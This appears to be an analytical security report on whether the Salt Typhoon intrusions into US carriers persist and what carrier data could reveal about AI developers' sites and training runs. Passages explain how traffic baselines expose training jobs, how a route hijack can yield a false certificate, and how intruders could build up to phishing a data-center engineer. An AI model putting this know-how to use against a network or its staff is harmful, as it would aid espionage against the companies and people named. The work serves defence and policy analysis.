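A false route announcement most exposes an AI developer's public services and any encrypted tunnels that cross the internet between its offices. A hijacker who diverts a tunnel is limited to traffic analysis, and only while the diversion lasts. He may get finer data than flow records provide, but anyone who monitors routing can see the false route, whereas an intruder who reads counters on a carrier's router leaves no such public trace.

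A hijacker could also try to defeat the encryption on a public website. Browsers trust a site because a certificate authority vouches for its encryption key, and authorities often check an applicant by connecting to the site's address. Someone who has diverted traffic to that address can answer the check and try to obtain a false certificate. Authorities now commonly repeat the check from several parts of the world, and a developer who monitors the public logs of new certificates might spot the fraud.

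False route announcements can't redirect traffic on dark fiber or a wavelength service, because no router along the way looks up an internet address to decide where to send it. On an Ethernet private line or a carrier-managed private network, the carrier's equipment does forward packets, but it follows the carrier's own settings for that customer and ignores public announcements. To redirect this traffic, someone would have to control the carrier's equipment, as the Salt Typhoon hackers did.

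China Telecom leases its transmission capacity in the United States from major carriers, so an American developer's private line is unlikely to run over Chinese-owned fiber.

A developer can still expose private traffic by accident. Many companies configure their office routers to switch to a tunnel over the public internet when the leased line fails, and a false announcement could divert the tunnel's traffic until the line is repaired. A training link that carries several terabits per second would rarely have such a backup, because few developers would buy that much internet capacity and leave it idle.

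## Whether the intruders have been removed

In December 2024, AT&T said its network was clear of the hackers, and Verizon said it had contained the incident. Nobody has published enough evidence to show whether they were right. If both were, an AI developer that leases lines from them has to worry mainly about what the hackers copied before then. Otherwise, the hackers may have had almost two more years to watch the same lines.

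### Why months of access matter more than a day

A day of traffic readings shows how busy a link was that day. To notice a change, an intruder has to know the link's normal traffic, including how weekdays differ from weekends.

Suppose a link's average daily use has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a new training job raises it by 6 points. An intruder who compares one day before the job starts with one day after will probably miss the rise, because the difference between two ordinary days has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If he compares the average of 60 days before with the average of 30 days after, that standard deviation falls to about 2.2 points (10 × √(1/60 + 1/30)), and a 6-point rise stands out. This calculation treats each day as independent, so he would need a longer record for a link that has busy weeks and quiet weeks.

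A copy of a carrier's customer order database shows only the lines an AI developer had ordered when the copy was made. An intruder who wants to learn about next year's data centers has to stay in the network or come back.

A carrier's monitoring server may hold years of traffic readings, so an intruder who gets back in for one evening could copy everything the carrier recorded while he was locked out.

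Joseph Lin, chief executive of Twenty Technologies, argues in his testimony to a US commission on China, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), that hackers of this kind value lasting access more than any single theft. He says they stay to learn how a network is built, who uses it and what its "administrative rhythms" are. He draws on public reports and offers no new evidence about the hackers' orders, but his view fits the case in which they kept their access for three years. If he is right, they would probably try to return after being evicted.

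### What the carriers have said and shown

In early December 2024, US officials told reporters that they didn't know the full scope of the attack or how much access the hackers still had, according to Fortune (2024). AT&T and Verizon made their announcements less than four weeks later. The carriers may have finished removing the hackers in those weeks, or they may have known more about their own networks than the officials did. But they have not published a forensic report, a count of the routers they examined or the date of the hackers' last login.

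A carrier that says it has "contained" the hackers may mean only that they can't spread any further, which is a weaker claim than saying they have been "removed". T-Mobile's security chief, Simon, wrote in November 2024 that "we do not see these or other attackers in our systems at this time". That is a careful description of what his team had observed, but a carrier that had overlooked the hackers could honestly write the same sentence.

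CyberScoop reports that some of the world's largest telecommunications companies first heard of Salt Typhoon from the Wall Street Journal. That gives some reason to doubt how much the carriers could see.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has accused telecom companies of blocking the release of a report on Salt Typhoon. She wants hearings to force AT&T and Verizon to disclose how they responded, according to CyberScoop. The companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a full account would help the hackers avoid detection next time. That reason doesn't apply to a short summary of how many devices they checked and who verified the work.

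In their November 2025 letter, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner warned of a "continuing threat" and mentioned that state hackers had recently broken into a major supplier to American carriers. They didn't name a carrier that the Salt Typhoon hackers still occupied, so their doubts are not evidence that the hackers are still in the carriers' networks.

### How T-Mobile cut a cable

T-Mobile has given the most detailed public account of removing the intruders. According to SC Media's August 2026 summary of reports by Bloomberg and TechCrunch, the company's staff spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity. They traced the activity to a compromised system in a data center in Bellevue, Washington, where Simon and three colleagues cut the system's cable.

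An intruder with an administrator's password can remotely restore a connection that was shut off by command, but he can't reconnect a severed cable without sending someone into the building. Cutting the cable also takes effect at once, so he has no time to delete logs or open another route through the same connection. But it doesn't remove him from other systems he may have reached or invalidate passwords he has already copied.

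T-Mobile also disconnected the wireline provider's network, from which the attempts had come. Simon wrote that this provider "was – and may still be – compromised", but didn't name it. The public accounts don't make clear whether the cable in Bellevue was part of that connection.

Simon's 2024 statement gives a shorter timeline than the later reports. He wrote that T-Mobile had detected the attempts "within the last few weeks" and had seen none like them before. The months of searching may have come before that discovery, in which case the accounts agree.

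T-Mobile's success is only partly encouraging for AI developers, because they lease their lines from wireline carriers. Simon credited part of that success to T-Mobile's network, which is newer than many others, operates almost entirely in the United States and includes very little wireline service. Wireline carriers often run older equipment from many manufacturers and connect to far more business customers. They have more places to search for intruders and can't disconnect a neighboring network as easily, because their customers' private lines may cross it.

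T-Mobile's *T‑Mobile presenta su transformación en ciberseguridad en un nuevo informe* (2026) announces that almost all of the company's workforce now uses hardware security keys instead of passwords, and that theft of employees' credentials through phishing has fallen by more than 99 percent. The company also counted 37 percent more intrusion attempts over a recent 12-month period. These are T-Mobile's own figures, and the company doesn't attribute the attempts to any group. The keys address a weakness, because the Salt Typhoon hackers relied heavily on stolen passwords, but the keys don't protect a router that still accepts an old local account.

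### Why eviction is hard to verify

Proving that no intruder remains is much harder for a carrier than proving that it found one, because the carrier has to find every device the intruder changed. Suppose the hackers altered 30 routers, and the carrier's search has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 30 is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. If the chance of finding each router is 99 percent, the chance of finding them all is still only 74 percent. The hackers may need only one router that the search missed to get back into the others.

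Malware on a router can also hide the intruder's changes from the engineers who search it, as Fire Ant's could. Using a separate machine to compare the router's software with a clean copy from the manufacturer is more reliable than reading the settings the router displays. The carrier can also reinstall the software, but it must then avoid restoring the intruder's changes from a backup of the old settings. On a router that serves hundreds of customers, either job may require a service interruption scheduled weeks ahead.

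The hackers also deleted logs, so a log without suspicious entries proves little. Even complete logs cover a limited period. If a carrier keeps them for one year and the hackers entered three years ago, its engineers can't see the first break-in or the passwords the hackers used then.

An intruder who logs in with an engineer's account looks like the engineer, unless the time, place or commands are unusual. The carrier therefore has to replace all the passwords and shared secrets that the hackers might have copied. If it changes them router by router while one compromised router is still capturing logins, the hackers may collect the new passwords too.

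Finally, a carrier can clean its own network completely and still be connected to another carrier's compromised network. Each carrier's announcement covers only the equipment the carrier controls.

### Activity since the carriers' announcements

The hackers continued to operate after the exposure. The security company Recorded Future found more intrusions at telecommunications companies in December 2024 and January 2025, around the time AT&T and Verizon made their announcements. It later found the hacked devices at addresses belonging to Comcast and six other companies. According to Lin's testimony, Canadian authorities reported that the hackers had probably compromised telecommunications infrastructure in Canada in 2025. In October 2025, the security company Darktrace said it had seen Salt Typhoon targeting communications networks in Europe, according to TechRadar.

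In January 2026, the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had compromised email systems used by staff of the House committee on China and had targeted aides on the foreign affairs, intelligence and armed services committees. According to TechRadar's summary, the newspaper's sources were people familiar with the matter. It was unclear whether the hackers had read lawmakers' own email, and neither the FBI nor the White House had commented. In February 2026, Norway confirmed that Salt Typhoon had hacked organizations there.

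This is good evidence that the group is still active and that publicity did not stop it. It is much weaker evidence on whether the hackers are still inside AT&T, Verizon or Lumen. A congressional email system isn't a carrier, and hackers who lose access to one carrier may respond by turning to other targets.

The growing number of known victims is an equally poor guide. CyberScoop reported a total of around 80 companies in 2025, and SC Media reported hundreds in August 2026. Some of the increase may come from new intrusions, but investigators also keep discovering old ones, and the outlets may not count the same things.

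### The security rules and the review board

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA, the wiretap law, requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring carriers to certify every year that they have a cybersecurity plan. Ten months later, under its new chair, Brendan Carr, the commission reversed the ruling. The majority argued that the earlier commission had misread the law and that working with carriers on voluntary improvements would be more effective.

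Wyden and Warner had asked the administration to press the FCC to keep mandatory minimum standards. In February, Wyden said in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that the federal government still did not require phone companies to meet minimum cybersecurity standards.

Congress wrote CALEA to make wiretaps possible, and a general duty to secure a whole network goes well beyond that purpose. But the carriers' record before 2024 gives little reason to expect that voluntary measures will be enough. An AI developer would probably know little more today if the FCC had kept the ruling and the proposed certificates, because neither would have required a carrier to publish proof that the hackers were gone.

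The Cyber Safety Review Board might have produced that proof. The board, made up of government officials and private experts, investigated major hacks and published its findings. In 2024, it released a detailed, critical report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The government had directed it to investigate Salt Typhoon, but in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees, saying it wanted to avoid misusing resources. Wyden and Warner called the decision perplexing. Without the board, the public depends mainly on carriers to report on themselves and on agencies that rarely name the carriers.

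### The withheld 2022 report

The report that CISA commissioned in 2022, *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*, became public in redacted form in November 2026. Gallagher gives the fullest account of its contents and of the dispute within CISA. Much of the 111-page report concerns SS7, the old protocol that the hackers used for some reconnaissance. EPIC notes that the report also covers Diameter, a newer protocol that does a similar job in 4G networks.

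Networks also use both protocols to request a phone's location from other networks. Engineers designed SS7 for a small group of carriers that trusted one another, so a network may answer a request without checking whether the sender has a good reason for it. An attacker can use this to locate a phone, intercept its texts or redirect its calls, according to EPIC (2024).

The attacker first needs an address, known as a global title, to send such requests. IT Brew (2024) reported that Kevin Briggs, then a senior CISA official, told the FCC he had seen "reliable information" that American carriers had leased these addresses to entities abroad. Requests from a leased address can appear to come from the carrier that owns it.

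The report warned about stolen data as well as the international links between carriers. According to an excerpt in EPIC's *Politico* post, the report considered unlawfully acquired data combined with malicious access to American networks the "largest threat vector" for those protecting subscribers. For example, an intruder who already has a stolen customer list knows which phone numbers to look up.

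CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, told Gallagher that the report contained nothing new, that 4G and 5G networks don't use SS7 and that carriers have already dealt with the weakness. But even on upgraded networks, phones may switch to SS7 for calls or texts, according to EPIC (2024). CTIA's point about 4G also doesn't address the concerns about Diameter. In 2024, the group told the FCC that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had detected no recent incidents of the kind Briggs described. This is somewhat reassuring, but two of the four later admitted that Salt Typhoon had breached them by other means.

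CISA has given several reasons for withholding the report or not acting on it. In court, it claimed the report was privileged. It also said the report's authors made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. In Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025), a spokeswoman stressed that the vulnerabilities dated back to the mid-1990s. A month later, according to Wyden, the agency's acting director told him that publication would threaten the country's cybersecurity.

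These reasons are compatible only if attackers can still exploit the old weaknesses, as Wyden and EPIC had been arguing. Briggs gave Gallagher a less flattering explanation, that his superiors feared the report would damage CISA's relationship with the telecommunications industry because it criticized the companies' security and recommended more regulation.

The report can't show whether Salt Typhoon is still in the carriers' networks, because it was finished two years before the intrusions became public. But it shows that removing the hackers from routers would not end every threat to an AI developer's staff. Someone locked out of a carrier's systems might still use SS7 to locate an engineer's phone, though not to measure traffic on a leased data line.

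### What a customer can assume about its carrier

An AI developer can't find out from public sources whether its carrier is free of intruders, and it would be unwise to plan as though it were. A line may also cross several companies' networks, and each added carrier lowers the chance that all of them are free of intruders. As a hypothetical example, if each of three carriers independently has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all three are free of intruders is about 51 percent.

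Even after a carrier removes the hackers, they may still have records they copied in 2024. The developer can replace any passwords or encryption keys that were stored in the carrier's systems, but it can't easily move a data center whose address appears in an old order. The hackers are less likely to have details of lines the developer ordered after they were successfully removed.

The hackers may not be watching the developer's own line. They selected their targets, and no public source names an AI developer as one. Even if they are still in the carrier's network, they may not have access to the routers that carry the developer's traffic. Removing the hackers would also leave the Chinese state carriers' equipment in American data centers. Insurance Journal reports that members of Congress want that equipment taken out.

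The developer can learn more by asking about its own line than from a general announcement. It can ask the carrier whether anyone has reinstalled the software on the provider edge routers at both ends of the line, when the carrier last replaced the administrators' passwords, how long it keeps logs and whether an outside firm has examined those routers. A carrier may refuse to answer an ordinary customer, but a developer ordering a large private network has more leverage, especially before it signs. The developer can also require in the contract that the carrier report any later intrusion into the equipment that serves the developer.

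## How much carrier data would add to other sources on AI developers

An intelligence service that wants to know what an AI developer is doing can read its announcements, photograph its buildings from space, recruit its staff or hack its computers. Data from a hacked carrier is useful only if it reveals something these sources miss, or provides the same information sooner or more easily. It's unknown whether the Salt Typhoon hackers used their access to learn about AI developers.

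### Whom the hackers targeted

No known official statement or press report says that the hackers sought data on AI developers or cloud companies. The closest is the reported breach of the data-center operator Digital Realty, which rests on one anonymous source. In Defense One's version of the Nextgov story, *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025), the analyst Eric Hanselman assumes that the hackers want to see more of what happens inside data centers. He was commenting on the reported breach and had no separate evidence of their aims. Telecom carriers and governments also use Digital Realty's buildings, so the hackers could have had reasons unrelated to AI for going there.

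Officials do name telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military networks as targets. NSA, CISA and FBI say the stolen data can help Chinese intelligence "identify and track their targets' communications and movements around the world". Hotel bookings, travel records and phone records all serve that purpose. ITPro reports that the hackers also spent almost a year in US National Guard networks, where they may have seen sensitive information about military and law enforcement operations.

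These targets suggest an interest in people and governments rather than in data centers. But Beijing could also want to follow an AI researcher's movements, and the hackers would need no new kind of data to do so.

The absence of AI developers from the list of known victims is weak evidence that the hackers ignored them. Hundreds of organizations received warnings in December 2024 that the hackers might have compromised them, according to Defense One, and very few of their names are public. Norway's police security service confirmed that Salt Typhoon had hacked organizations there but didn't name them, according to ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'*. One of Defense One's sources also said that outside lawyers had told security staff at two major US carriers not to look for signs of the hackers, which would leave those carriers unable to tell customers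 whether anyone was watching them.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the hackers collected data on at least one AI developer, and a 20 percent chance that the public would have heard by now if they had. The lack of public reports so far should lower the 30 percent estimate only to about 26 percent.

### Espionage against AI developers by other routes

There is much better evidence that Chinese organizations want what American AI developers have. Most of it concerns distillation, in which a company trains a model on the replies of a more capable one. Distillation is a common research technique, and the dispute is over companies that do it secretly, on a large scale and against the other developer's terms of use.

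In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million replies from its Claude models, according to Just Security. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

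On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI formally made the accusation in a joint advisory that names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies think the government was probably aware of it. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the talk of distillation a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

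These campaigns don't depend on hacked carriers. A company that wants to copy a model's abilities needs the text of its replies. It can get that text by opening an account, but can't read it in encrypted packets. The agencies also focus on accounts and prompts in their advice to developers. They recommend looking for unusual patterns of use, subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers and sharing information with other providers.

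State hackers are a separate threat, and the evidence about them changed during 2026. In February, Google reported that it had seen no direct attacks by skilled state groups on leading models or generative AI products. By September, its threat researchers included espionage groups among the attackers increasingly targeting AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Their main example was UNC6508, a Chinese state group that targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

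The two reports are compatible, because the second covers many more kinds of organization and interest may also have grown between them. The example concerns research institutions, not a leading AI company, but it shows that at least one Chinese state group has orders, or sees a market, for AI research. If Salt Typhoon's customers share that interest, they have a reason to search the carrier data they already hold.

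### What each source is best at showing

Carrier data is strongest on dates and relationships, and weakest on anything technical.

| Question | Public record | Insider or hacked developer | Hacked carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the sites? | Land sales, permits and satellite images, usually by the time construction starts | The full list, including sites still under negotiation | Addresses on orders, sometimes before the public knows who is building |
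| How large are they? | Fairly good estimates of power | The number and type of chips | The capacity of the links, a poor guide to the number of chips |
| When does a training run start? | Rarely known until later | The schedule | The day traffic rises, if the run uses a link the carrier can measure |
| How big is the model? | Guesses from its price and speed, unless the developer publishes it | The exact figure | A very wide range |
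| Is a release near? | Leaks, customer trials and hints from the company | The planned date, which may still change | Possibly the copying of a finished model to the sites that will serve it |
| Who works with whom? | Deals that companies announce or regulators require them to disclose | Contracts and email | Calls and private lines, including those behind unannounced deals |

Carrier data would probably add little to the public record on where AI data centers are and how large they are. A large data center needs land, a grid connection and usually a permit for its backup generators, and anyone who buys satellite images can watch its construction. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public list of large AI data centers and estimates their power from satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially helpful for these estimates because nearly all the electricity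 the chips use turns into heat that the building has to remove.

For example, if the cooling units outside a building could handle about 300 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the building has room for 150,000 to 200,000 chips. An intruder who read the carrier's order for the same building would learn the capacity of its links, but couldn't make a comparable estimate from it.

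A satellite image shows what a data center could run, but not what it's running on a given day. Half of the halls might be empty, or the developer might be using the chips to serve customers. Traffic on a link to another site can help reveal a training run, but only one that uses both sites. A run that fits inside one campus may send almost nothing over a carrier's lines.

An insider or a hacker with broad access to the developer's systems can answer every question in the table. But their knowledge usually covers only one company, and a service can't always trust an insider, who may exaggerate to earn more money or may be working for the FBI. Carrier data could help check an insider's account. If he says that a large run between two sites began in early March, but traffic on the link didn't change until May, the service has a reason to doubt him.

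Carrier data is also easier to interpret alongside other sources. If traffic rises three weeks after satellite images show a finished new data center hall, and a supplier has just announced a large delivery of chips, a new training job becomes a much better explanation for the rise.

### Microsoft's data center in Wisconsin

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is a good example because the company has published so much about it. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes three buildings on 315 acres, with 1.2 million square feet under roof, and names the Nvidia chips they use. The company has also disclosed that its AI data centers run some of OpenAI's work and that the Wisconsin site is connected to one in Atlanta for joint training.

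Those announcements give the site's location, rough size, purpose and users, and identify the other site it works with. Stolen carrier files would now add little on these points. They would have been more useful before the announcements, since someone had to arrange the fiber between the two cities before Microsoft could connect them. An intruder who found orders for that route could have guessed at the plan early, but would have had to recognize that the route was for AI and not for Microsoft's ordinary cloud business.

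The public record doesn't show when Microsoft uses the two sites together. Traffic readings could show when a joint run starts, pauses and ends, but a hacked carrier can't provide them for fiber that Microsoft lights itself. To get them, an intruder would have to break into Microsoft, where he could also find out which job was running.

Carrier data might reveal more about a smaller developer. If the developer leased an Ethernet line between two less publicized sites, the carrier could measure the line's traffic, and less about the sites would already be public. Carrier data therefore adds the most for developers that say little in public and let carriers run their networks.

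### The case for collecting it

An intelligence service that has already broken into a carrier to follow politicians can collect data on AI developers with very little extra effort. A few large carriers serve many AI developers, so one intrusion may cover several companies. The counter readings continue day and night, and the developer cannot tell that anyone is taking them. If a company that nobody had noticed releases an impressive model, years of stored readings may show when its traffic started to grow.

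Lin makes a broader version of this argument. He told the US commission on China that telecommunications data is central to Chinese intelligence because it shows who communicates with whom, when, from where and "through which systems". His reasons for staying in a network include collecting intelligence, keeping options open for a crisis and "target development", which means learning enough about a person or system to attack them later.

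At an AI developer, this might begin with an order that gives the address of a new data center. The carrier's router settings show which port serves the site and the customer edge router's IP address. Fault tickets give the name and phone number of the engineer who maintains that router, and call records show which equipment supplier she deals with. The hackers can then send her a convincing message posing as that supplier, or try to reach the router from the carrier's side.

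Some of this information is available elsewhere, since engineers describe their jobs online and suppliers publicize their customers. The address of a router on a private line is much harder to find publicly. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the hackers may return to individual systems for follow-on operations, so a list of routers could stay useful for some time.

Stolen data can also reach people who didn't order the theft. Lin cites US criminal cases from 2025 in which Chinese contractors hacked partly on their own initiative and sold the results to several state customers. Those cases involved other groups, but the August 2025 advisory ties similar companies to activity that overlaps with Salt Typhoon. A contractor could steal call records for one agency and later sell them to another that is interested in AI. Nobody has reported such a sale, and it would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

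### The case against it

The main objection to seeking carrier data is that an AI developer's most valuable assets, including its model weights, training code and unpublished research, never pass through a carrier in readable form. Even perfect traffic readings reveal only when the developer was busy, whereas the weights let whoever has them run the model. An intelligence service with a limited number of skilled hackers might reasonably send them after the developer instead of a carrier.

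Recent attacks by Volt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group, support this view. According to Help Net Security, the group attacked the systems that companies use to manage their networks and computers, including products from Cisco, N-able and VeloCloud. From there it could identify administrators and important machines without moving through the network one step at a time, and it left little evidence. A hacker who took over a similar system at an AI developer would get much of what carrier data offers for target development and would also gain some control over the machines.

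Hackers can also break into AI developers' systems without using carrier data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a criminal group called UNC6780 hides malicious code in open-source software packages to steal credentials for AI tools. The group sells the credentials to other criminals. AI developers use open-source packages heavily, so the same technique could work against them.

Hacking an AI developer directly is also riskier, because its security staff watch their own network and can shut out an intruder they find. They can't inspect a carrier's routers. For an intelligence service that has failed to get into a developer, or doesn't want to risk discovery, carrier data may be the best source left. The data is a useful supplement but a poor reason to break into a carrier, because so much of it is ambiguous or already public.

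The best-known guidance on protecting AI models also focuses on theft from the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, defines five security levels based on which attackers each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually defeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
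| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For an AI developer that wasn't the main target, broad campaigns like Salt Typhoon's probably belong at level 4. A dedicated attempt by China to steal a leading model's weights would belong at level 5.

For the highest level, the RAND researchers propose physical limits on how much data can leave the networks that hold the weights, and completely isolated networks for training. Limiting outbound data works because weights are large. If a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and the only outbound connection carries 10 megabits per second, a thief needs about 18.5 days at full speed to copy it out, which gives the security team time to notice.

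A developer can't put such a limit on the link between two sites that train a model together, because the sites may need to exchange terabits per second. It has to treat both sites as one protected network and place the limit around that network. The carrier's fiber then runs inside a network that is supposed to be isolated, and only the encryption at each end keeps it isolated.

The levels rate protection against theft of the weights, so a developer could reach level 5 and still reveal its training dates to hackers inside its carrier. To hide the dates, it would have to keep the traffic on the link at a constant rate.
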